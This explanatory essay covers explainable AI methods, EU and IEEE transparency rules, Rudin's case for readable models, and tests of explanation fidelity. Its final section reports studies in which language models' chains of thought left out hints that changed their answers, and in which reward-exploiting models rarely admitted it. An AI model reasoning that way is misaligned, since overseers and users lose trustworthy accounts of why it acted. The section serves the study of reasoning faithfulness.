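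Examples of similar cases are popular and easy to produce, but Mohseni and colleagues warn that these examples can mislead when the training data cover some kinds of cases much better than others. If the lender has few records of self-employed people, the "similar" applications it shows a musician may not be similar in the ways that matter.

### How a local surrogate works

Most of these explanations need a separate method when the model is a black box. Mueller and colleagues compare many such methods to a scientific experiment, in which a researcher changes one thing to see whether the result changes. For example, a program can cover one region of a picture at a time and check whether the network still recognises a dog. If the network fails when the ears are covered, the ears contributed to the recognition.

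LIME does something similar with a loan application. It chooses its simple function *g*, the local surrogate, to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + *Ω*(*g*), with *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² ÷ *σ*²)

The sum runs over the altered copies *z* of the application *x*. The squared term measures how far the surrogate's score is from the black box's score *f*(*z*). *D* is the distance between a copy and the original, so *π*(*z*) gives nearby copies more weight, and *σ* sets how quickly that weight falls with distance. *Ω*(*g*) penalizes complexity, which keeps the explanation to a few features.

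Somebody has to choose *σ*, and the choice can change the explanation. Suppose the method varies only the size of the loan, measured as a share of the applicant's income:

| Loan | Share of income | Black-box score | Weight if *σ* = 0.1 | Weight if *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| 12,000 (original) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15,000 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
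| 24,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | almost 0 | 0.53 |

With *σ* = 0.1, the large loan hardly counts, and the best straight line has a slope of 2. Borrowing 3,000 less, a tenth of her income, would therefore cut the applicant's score by 0.20. With *σ* = 0.5, the large loan flattens the line to a slope of about 0.8, so the same change appears to cut her score by only 0.08, from 0.60 to 0.52. That is still above the limit of 0.50, so she might not apply again. The black box would have given her 0.40 and accepted her.

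The narrow setting does better here because the black box follows a straight line near this applicant. With a more jagged model, a very narrow setting could pick up a small local bump and miss the general trend.

### How Shapley values work

Shapley values divide the black box's score among the features. Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to share a gain among the people who produced it together. In a loan model, the features take the place of the people.

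Take another applicant, whose risk score is 0.80. To keep the example small, suppose that the model uses only income and postcode, and that it would give these scores if it knew only some of the information:

- Neither feature: 0.30
- Income only: 0.50
- Postcode only: 0.40
- Both: 0.80

The amount that a feature adds depends on which one comes first, so the method tries both orders and takes the average.

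| Order | Added by income | Added by postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Postcode first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Income gets credit for 0.30 and postcode for 0.20. Together they account for the full difference of 0.50 between the starting score and the final one, and Shapley values always add up in this way. For *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

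*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*S* ranges over every set of features without *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the model has only those features. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The second is how much the score changes when *i* is added to *S*. With two features, both shares are ½, which gives the averages in the table.

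A model with 20 features has more than a million possible sets of features, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. It also needs a way to treat a feature as unknown, because most models can't run with a blank. It commonly fills the blank with values from other applicants and averages the scores. This can produce odd combinations, such as a very low income with a postcode where only rich people live.

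If the lender ignored the applicant's address and used only her income, her score would fall by 0.30, from 0.80 to 0.50. An applicant who sees "postcode: 0.20" might wrongly expect it to fall by only 0.20. The difference arises because income and postcode have a joint effect. Separately, income adds 0.20 and postcode adds 0.10, which would bring the score to 0.60. The remaining 0.20 appears only when the model uses both. The method splits that remainder equally between the two features, so the applicant cannot see the joint effect in the final figures.

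LIME and Shapley values show which features mattered for a decision, but they don't list the steps the model took. Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge that such explainers generally describe why a model made a prediction but not how. MYCIN's explanations consisted of steps, so these newer methods serve the same goal with a different kind of explanation. Experiments are needed to determine whether those explanations are accurate.

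### What the EU's AI Act requires

Lawmakers often use "transparency" to mean that one party must give another certain information, which may have little to do with how a model works. Three articles of the EU's AI Act show the range of these disclosure requirements.

| Article | Who informs whom | About what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider of a high-risk system informs the deployer | Its purpose, accuracy, risks and oversight, and how to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
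| 50 | Providers and deployers inform the people exposed | That they are dealing with AI or with content that AI made | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | The deployer informs a person affected by a decision | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

Article 50 requires simple disclosure. According to the European Commission, companies must tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system and must put machine-readable marks on generated content. It is useful for a customer to know that she is talking to a chatbot, but this doesn't tell her how it picks its answers.

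Article 13 comes closer to the older goals. The current wording on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. If the lender buys its model from a software company, the company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The company must supply clear instructions, but they have to describe the model's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A company that sells a black box without an explainer could presumably omit that description, provided the lender's staff can still interpret the score. The instructions go to the lender, so the applicant receives nothing under Article 13.

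The two dates for Article 13 depend on the kind of system. The earlier one is for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. The later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Both dates were originally sooner, with the Annex III deadline set for 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline. The text on EUR-Lex attributes the extension to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment also exempts most systems already in use when the requirements begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that launches its model in November 2027 and doesn't change the design afterward might never have to meet the requirements.

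According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the applicant has her own right to "clear and meaningful explanations" if a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It could perhaps do so by telling her that the model scored her at 0.60, that the limit is 0.50 and that a loan officer confirmed the refusal. The article does not mention weights, features or the model's internal workings, so how much more she could demand is a matter of interpretation.

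It is also unclear whether she can use the right yet. An annotated copy of the law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, lists the article as taking effect on 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Even then, Article 86 may add little, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and an opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contains an equivalent one.

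Vague duties of this kind are older than the AI Act. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) found that existing law already required medical AI to be transparent and explainable, though it was often unclear to what degree.

### Two standards

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, is much closer to the expert-system tradition. According to IEEE, its general principle is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. *Why* and *how* were MYCIN's two commands, and the principle applies to any autonomous system, whether or not it learned from data.

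*IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper by members of several universities and companies on the draft standard, explains how the standard makes this principle testable. It defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and meaningful to the person who receives it. Mohseni and colleagues describe research on explanations that companies word to deceive users for someone else's benefit. These would fail the honesty requirement even if users found them clear.

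The draft sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each level is a pass-or-fail requirement. A care robot might let its user ask "why did you do that?" and, at a higher level, "what would you do if I fell down?" Certifiers start with documents on how the maker tested the system, and at higher levels may need source code and details of the training data. An accident investigator wants a record of events, like the one an aircraft's flight recorder keeps.

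Loan recommendation systems are within the draft's scope, so the lender could try to specify a transparency level for each group. A high level may be hard to reach. *IEEE P7001* acknowledges that transparency can be very difficult to design into neural networks, and the working group deliberately set some requirements beyond current practice. The standard therefore applies the goals of intelligible systems to learned models without showing that developers can meet them.

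The transparency taxonomy ISO/IEC 12792, which ISO (2025) published in November 2025, treats transparency as disclosure. The headings in ISO's final draft go far beyond the model. Access to a system's internal elements is one of dozens, alongside labour practices, environmental effects, uses that the maker rules out, and the data's origin and known biases.

Much of this would help an auditor, and some of it, such as the origin of the data, could reveal problems that an explanation of a single refusal would not. But even if the lender filled in nearly every heading, an applicant who read the whole document might still not know whether to ask for 9,000 next time.

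## The view that only readable models can inherit those goals

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against attaching an explainer to a black box. When a decision can seriously affect someone's life, she wants organisations to use a model that people can read. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from how the model makes its decision. If she is right, only learned models that are simple enough to read can inherit many of the older goals.

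### The trouble with a second model

Rudin mainly criticizes post hoc explainers that imitate a black box. She argues that an explainer can't imitate the black box perfectly, because a perfect imitation that people could read would make the black box unnecessary. The explainer must therefore be wrong in some cases, and people get wrong explanations in those cases.

Suppose the lender explains its neural network's decisions with a small decision tree trained to imitate the network, and the two agree on 90% of applications. Out of 1,000 applicants, 100 would get an explanation that leads to the opposite of the decision they received. For example, a refused applicant could follow her path through the tree and find that it ends in "accept".

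The lender can find these 100 people by comparing the two models' outputs. The other 900 explanations are harder to check, since two models can arrive at the same decision in different ways. Rudin's example is predicting whether someone released from jail will be arrested again. Most models for this use age and criminal record but not race. Race is correlated with both in her data, so an explainer could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. The explanation for a black defendant would then give his race as the reason for the prediction, although the model had no data on his race.

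In 1991, Moore and Paris ruled out this kind of gap by requiring explanations to come from the same knowledge as the decisions. A readable model automatically meets this requirement, which an imitation of another model breaks by design. Some expert systems also broke it. For example, *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes REX, which used one system to solve problems and another to explain the solutions.

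Rudin takes the argument too far when she says that people who can't trust the explanations can't trust the black box either. An explainer that is wrong about 100 applicants doesn't make the network's predictions any worse, and the lender can check those predictions against repayment records.

Rudin's argument about imitation also doesn't cover every post hoc explanation. For example, a lender can test the claim "If you ask for 9,000, we will accept" by running the black box on that application. Rudin instead objects to such advice because a smaller loan, less debt or a better-paid job might each reverse the refusal, and the lender doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant.

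### How a computer learns a short list of rules

People wrote MYCIN's rules by hand, but an algorithm can also learn rules from data. CORELS, which Rudin helped to develop, searches for the rule list *f* with the lowest value of

share of past cases that *f* gets wrong + *λ* × number of rules in *f*

Here *λ* is the penalty for adding a rule. If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases, which is 500 of the lender's 50,000 past loans. If a list of three rules gets 20% of the loans wrong, its total is 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23. A fourth rule that cuts the errors to 19.5% would raise the total to 0.195 + 0.04 = 0.235, so CORELS leaves it out.

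There are far too many possible lists to try one by one. CORELS uses theorems to discard huge groups of them at once, and can still prove that no better list exists. Older methods add one condition at a time, and Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate.

On criminal records from Broward County in Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to produce this list, which predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

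- IF the person is male and aged 18 to 20, THEN predict arrest.
- ELSE IF the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, THEN predict arrest.
- ELSE IF the person has more than three prior offences, THEN predict arrest.
- ELSE predict no arrest.

Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions, false positives and false negatives.

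The short list also leaves less room for typing mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error is about 73% for 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and about 3% for the three that the list uses. A judge can also see that the list leaves out how serious the current crime is, and can consider the seriousness separately. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

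Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, so the comparison is weaker evidence against complex learned models than it appears. COMPAS is a black box because it is a trade secret, and Rudin believes that people could read it if the company published it. However, she cites other research in which standard machine learning methods were also about as accurate as readable ones at predicting new offences.

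### How a computer learns an additive model

Rules suit sharp limits, but many risks change gradually. An additive model handles these by learning a separate curve for each feature and adding up the results:

risk score = *f*₁(missed payments) + *f*₂(loan ÷ yearly income) + *f*₃(years in current job)

The lender's scoring formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In general, the curves can bend. For example, the risk might stay flat until the loan reaches 30% of the applicant's income and then climb steeply.

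One popular version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), starts with flat curves and cycles through the features many times, correcting one curve slightly at each step to reduce the remaining errors. The lender could print the finished curves as three graphs, and a loan officer could read an applicant's score off them.

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) points out that simple additive models miss interactions between features. For example, a short time in a job might matter only when the loan is large, and a model with a separate curve for each feature can't express that. Neural networks and large collections of trees can, which is one reason they are sometimes more accurate. Some additive models, including EBMs, can add a few graphs for pairs of features.

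Readable models still don't provide justifications for their predictions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. This matched the records, but only because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken that treatment away from them. A physician who sees "asthma lowers the risk" in a readable model has a good chance of noticing the problem, but has to supply the medical knowledge to do so.

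### Readable models that nobody can read

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues argue that very large rule bases are not simulatable, because no person could work through all the rules. MYCIN had hundreds of rules, so by that standard some of the systems that set the older goals would not count as readable.

Lipton also suggests that a linear model with a huge number of features, or a very deep decision tree, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He warns that the weights of a linear model can mislead readers. A model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive weight if its data leave out age and immune problems, since the people who get vaccinated may already be more vulnerable. Adding those features could make the weight negative.

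Linear models often need heavily processed inputs to compete with neural networks. The lender might, for example, replace "missed payments" with a complicated index built from 40 account statistics. The formula would stay short, but nobody could say what its main input meant. Lipton therefore thinks people should say which kind of interpretability they mean before calling a model interpretable.

Rudin's partial answer to the problem of size is that a long model can still give each person a short explanation. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of 300 conditions, such as "a recent late payment AND a high share of late payments". A refused applicant needs to see only one condition she met, because it is a true and sufficient reason for the refusal. But if she also met a second condition, fixing the first won't get her the loan. She also can't predict the lender's decision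 without the full list.

### Whether readable models predict less well

*The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) points out that the trade-off between readability and accuracy is a practical problem for US lenders, who have to give refused applicants specific reasons.

Rudin calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for readability. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as income and missed payments, she says simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well on the data, and her team won a prize with an additive model.

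Her theory is that this happens because any data set is finite, so many different models may fit it almost equally well. She calls this group of good models the Rashomon set, and thinks a large one probably contains at least one readable model. That's plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a good readable model exists for the lender's data or that anyone can find it.

Being able to read a model can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by interpreting the results to find and correct mistakes in the data.

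More recent work partly supports her. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, tested newer additive models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call that study strong evidence against the trade-off, but note that it covered few other kinds of readable model.

Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. EBMs and a method that searches for formulas predicted quantities best, while ordinary linear models were near the bottom. A study that uses only linear models to represent readable ones will therefore exaggerate the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, EBMs were only slightly ahead and most methods' results overlapped. All 16 methods were readable, so the comparison does not show how they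 would do against the best black boxes.

Those black boxes have improved since the FICO competition. For years the strongest were usually boosted trees, which are sequences of small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the developers of the neural network TabPFN, says that neural networks for tables of data have now overtaken boosted trees on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. The developers train TabPFN in advance on artificial data, and it can then predict from a new table without further training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 across 49 data sets, against 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some interpretable structure inside the network, but says that understanding of how it makes predictions is still very limited.

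Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared readable models directly with black boxes in *Medical Heuristic Learning*. They trained the models on 3,000 patients from each of two medical data sets and tested them on 1,000 others. One prediction task was to identify depression from blood measurements, and the other concerned patients in critical care. Half of the test patients were positive cases, so guessing would get about 50% right.

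| Model | Readable? | Accuracy, depression | Accuracy, critical care |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | No | 67.1% | 75.2% |
| EBM | Yes | 65.2% | 73.9% |
| APLR (a sum of bent straight lines) | Yes | 65.2% | 75.8% |
| CORELS | Yes | 59.8% | 71.3% |

On the depression data, the best black box correctly classified 36 more patients per 1,000 than the best readable models. On the critical care data, APLR did slightly better than either boosted-tree program. The trade-off between readability and accuracy therefore seems to exist only for some data, so the lender would have to test its own.

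This fits the weaker of two rules Rudin proposes, which requires anyone who introduces a black box to also report how accurate readable models are. Her stronger rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs as well. Based on these results, the stronger rule would allow LightGBM for depression but not for critical care.

### Images and text

Rudin's case is much weaker when the input is a picture, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. She accepts that neural networks have brought major gains here, and argues that researchers can build some interpretability into them. In one design, a network that identifies birds learns typical parts from its training pictures, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. It classifies a new picture by scoring how closely parts of the picture resemble these examples and adding up the scores.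 Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from.

These explanations are part of the calculation, so they avoid the problem of the second model. But a neural network still computes the resemblance, so a birdwatcher can see that it matched two birds' throats without being able to tell what made them count as similar.

Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues, two of whom worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue in *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems* (2021) that some tasks, such as finding cancer in medical images, allow no explicit rules at all. They think rejecting every AI solution people can't fully understand would waste much of the technology's potential. Lipton similarly worries that insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust could get in the way of better health care.

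For text, no readable model can summarise a contract, answer questions about it and write a program to process it, as large language models can. An organisation that wants to automate this work can follow Rudin's advice only by keeping the language model out of the high-stakes decision.

### Rules that a language model writes

Medical Heuristic Learning (MHL), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, does roughly that. A language model helps to write the rules, but the rules alone classify the patients. It works in five steps:

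1. A program summarises each feature in the training data, including how strongly it is related to the outcome.
2. The language model suggests a medical reason why each feature might matter, and a threshold for it.
3. The language model uses both sets of notes to write a first version of the rules as a short computer program.
4. The rules classify the training patients. The language model receives a sample of the mistakes, including any that its latest change introduced, and makes another small change, such as moving a threshold.
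5. The software keeps every working version and finally picks the one that does best on a separate set of patients.

In one run on the critical care data, the first version correctly identified about 95% of the positive cases but only about 15% of the negative ones. After nine revisions, the software chose a version that was much more balanced. Anyone can read each version and see what changed.

With 3,000 training patients, MHL was less accurate than every other model in the table, at 56.1% on depression and 70.5% on critical care, so Xu and colleagues are generous in describing its performance as comparable to the best existing methods. With only ten training patients, it was the most accurate on critical care, at 64.1%, while the next best method, EBM, reached 58.2%. The language model's medical knowledge probably helped, because accuracy fell to 57.0% when the researchers left out both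 sets of notes.

Even this result needs caution. MHL's final version was selected using another 1,000 patients whose outcomes were known, so the method relied on more than ten cases. On depression, its accuracy with ten training patients was 53.3%, barely better than guessing. Xu and colleagues emphasise a different measure, F1, which combines the share of positive cases that a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. MHL's F1 score on that task was the best among the methods that did not label everyone positive, but at 0.623 it was below the 0.667 that labelling everyone positive would have scored.

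MHL also partly provides the justifications that CORELS and additive models lack, because the language model has to write a short comment explaining each branch of the rules. Swartout's XPLAIN derived its instructions from stored medical facts, whereas in MHL the language model writes both the rule and the reason. The software checks whether the program is valid, not whether the reason is true. A rule might work for one reason while its comment convincingly gives another, so a physician still has to review it.

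The choice of language model also matters. Xu and colleagues tried seven configurations and found only small differences in F1, but the rules could behave quite differently. On the depression data, the rules that GPT-5.5 wrote caught 89.9% of positive cases but correctly cleared only 19.2% of negative ones. A clinic could discover this by testing the rules and then raise a threshold by hand.

So far, Xu and colleagues have tested MHL only on yes-or-no predictions from tables of clinical data. They leave open whether it could work with scans or doctors' notes, where readable models are furthest behind other models.

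## Whether explanations report what a learned model does

Anyone could check MYCIN's explanations against its written rules, but a neural network has no such rules, so an explanation of it could be quite wrong without anybody noticing.

Fidelity is therefore the first test of whether the older goals carry over to learned models. An explanation that describes something the model doesn't do can't help an applicant predict or contest a decision. Researchers have to test fidelity indirectly. They randomise a model's weights, delete features from its input, train it on a task where they know the right explanation, or intervene on its internal activity, and check whether the explanation fits what happens.

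### Randomising the model

The bluntest test is to replace a trained network's learned weights with random numbers and generate the explanation again. The new explanation should look very different from the original.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classification networks with random values, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input until no learned weights remained. At each stage they recomputed the saliency map and measured how closely it resembled the original.

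In another version, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, so a map that explains it should not look like good evidence for a 0.

| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the output changes if a pixel changes slightly | Passed |
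| GradCAM | The same for the network's last image-processing layer | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, dropping negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM combined with guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Integrated gradients | The sum of the gradients as the picture fades in from a blank | Mixed |

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights, the maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without training. People had probably accepted such maps because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird". With integrated gradients, the bird stayed visible after several layers were randomised, but the map now differed from the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which against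 it.

Passing this test shows that an explanation depends on the model, but not that the explanation is accurate. A method that always reported the opposite of the truth would also depend on the model.

Failing the original test may also prove less than it seemed to in 2018. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a test with a planted cause. The researchers made pictures that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so they knew which object each map should highlight. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version, so the result of the original test depended partly on the task. Planted causes give researchers a correct answer to compare with, but only in artificial tasks, because nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph.

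### Deleting features

An obvious way to test an explanation of a loan decision is to remove the features it marks as important and run the model again. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score drops when the important features are removed, and a larger drop indicates a better explanation. Sufficiency is how far the score drops when *only* those features are kept, so a smaller drop is better.

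The two measures can disagree. Suppose the lender's model starts every applicant at 0.30. It adds 0.15 for a large loan and a single 0.35 for missed payments, overdrafts, or both. An applicant with all three scores 0.80. One explanation gives missed payments as the main reason for her score, and another gives the large loan.

| Main reason given | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with nothing else | Sufficiency |
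|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.80 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Large loan | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Sufficiency ranks the explanation citing the missed payments higher, but comprehensiveness ranks the one citing the large loan higher, because the overdrafts keep the score up when the missed payments are removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses such reversals, in which two accepted measures rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and calls them a practical problem for developers and auditors. Customers learn very little from a high fidelity score unless the company advertising it also names the measure.

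Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a loan application with no income, and the model's response to them could be meaningless. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore makes fidelity depend on two conditions. The explanation must predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for those kinds of changes. Most lenders have never trained their models on incomplete applications, so a deletion test on those models would fail the second condition.

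### The impossibility theorems

Shapley values always sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, a property called completeness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness guarantees much less about the quality of an explanation than people assume.

A model with a single feature is enough to see the difficulty. An applicant asks for 0.4 of her yearly income and scores 0.60, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.50. Here are two models that the lender might be using, with the scores they give to her and to four other people who asked for different amounts:

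| Loan ÷ income | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 (the applicant) | 0.5 | 0.7 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Because each model has only one feature, that feature's Shapley value is her score minus the average, so both models give her the explanation "loan size: +0.10". Under model A, reducing the loan to 0.3 would lower her score to 0.40, so she should ask for less. Under model B, the same change would raise her score to 0.70, so she should ask for more. Model B would be an odd choice for a bank, but the explanation doesn't rule it out.

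The main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear means that when a model just adds up separate effects, the method treats each feature as if it were alone. SHAP, the most popular way of computing Shapley values for models, has both properties, and so do integrated gradients. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the people she is compared with include someone outside the range in question.
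- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and quite differently further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Now let someone use the attributions to test whether the model has a certain behaviour near the applicant, for example whether a bigger loan raises her score. Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the chance that it correctly reports its absence. The theorem states that

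specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Under this limit, a test's sensitivity and specificity can add up to at most 100%, so a test with 90% sensitivity can have a specificity of at most 10%. A coin flip, with 50% on both, already reaches this limit.

These are worst-case figures, each describing the model that the test handles worst. The SHAP values for a particular lender's model may still be right, but the theorem proves that an applicant who has only those values can't confirm that they are.

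Bilodeau and colleagues also examined whether attribution methods do better outside the worst case. For a family of very simple curves, they proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, including one on credit approval, and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output reacts strongly to small changes in the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but not reliably. On images, no method did noticeably better than guessing.

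The theorem leaves some useful things possible. Attributions are correct for linear models, and the gradient reliably detects the effects of sufficiently tiny changes. Anyone who can run the model can also skip the attribution and try many inputs. If *δ* is the size of the range to check, *ε* is the smallest effect that matters and *L* is the steepest the model can be, the chance of detecting a sensitive feature in *n* runs is

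1 − (1 − 2*ε* ÷ *Lδ*)ⁿ.

For a range of 0.05, an effect of 0.01 and a steepness of 1, five runs already give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of runs needed rises quickly when features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten features, which takes little computation for a small loan model but a lot for a huge one.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) turns this idea into a rule for choosing explanations. It counts a tool as inherently faithful only if running the model settles whether the tool's main claim is true. "If you ask for 9,000, we will accept" meets that standard, while "loan size contributed 0.10" does not. But such claims are narrow, and the one about 9,000 doesn't show whether a request for 10,000 would be accepted. Some edits to the input also describe impossible situations, and tests that use them should count as inconclusive.

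*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) when features rise and fall together, as income and rent do. If the lender trains its model twice, it may get two equally accurate versions, one relying mostly on income and the other on rent. A ranking that is faithful to each version has to change when the lender retrains. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one version or leave the two features tied. Rudin welcomed large sets of equally good models because one of them is probably readable, but such sets also make it harder to give a stable list of reasons.

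### Intervening on internal activity

Some of the newest tests work inside language models. Researchers can break a network's internal activity into features that each respond to something fairly specific. They can then artificially strengthen one feature and see how the output changes, which they call steering. An attribution method should be able to predict that change.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports two sets of steering tests on 116 such features, one using a linear model and the other a small neural network. The figures are correlations between the effects the method predicted and the effects steering had, so 1 would be perfect and 0 useless.

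| Method | How much a feature matters | Which way it pushes |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear model | 0.26 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.28 | Not significant |
| The linear model's own weights | – | 0.41 |

SHAP therefore had some success at identifying which features mattered, but none at predicting whether they raised or lowered the output. Integrated gradients did about equally well. The weakness on direction is what one would expect from the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. It is also the worse weakness for a refused applicant, since she needs to know which way to change her application. The readable weights did better on direction, which slightly supports Rudin's view.

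### Whether written reasoning is a reasoning trace

Many language models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces these steps as text, and nothing forces the text to include everything that influenced the answer, even though it often reads like a very good reasoning trace of the kind MYCIN had.

Researchers usually test this by adding something to the prompt that could change the model's answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it.

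The best-known experiment of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Anthropic published in 2025. It used six types of hint, including a suggestion from the user and information that the model was not supposed to have. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a long, careful-looking trace is no reason to assume that it is faithful. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

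Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 exam questions and 41,832 runs. The share of influential hints that the models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a company had trained its model mattered more than the model's size. The type of hint also mattered, and the models acknowledged suggestions from the user only 53.9% of the time. If a loan officer tells a model that she expects a refusal, the model might therefore recommend one and attribute it to the applicant's income without mentioning her suggestion.

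Young's keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so people who read only the answer miss most of them.

These percentages are not very exact. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The models also date from early 2026 or earlier. The results are better evidence that fidelity varies widely between models than of how any current model would perform.

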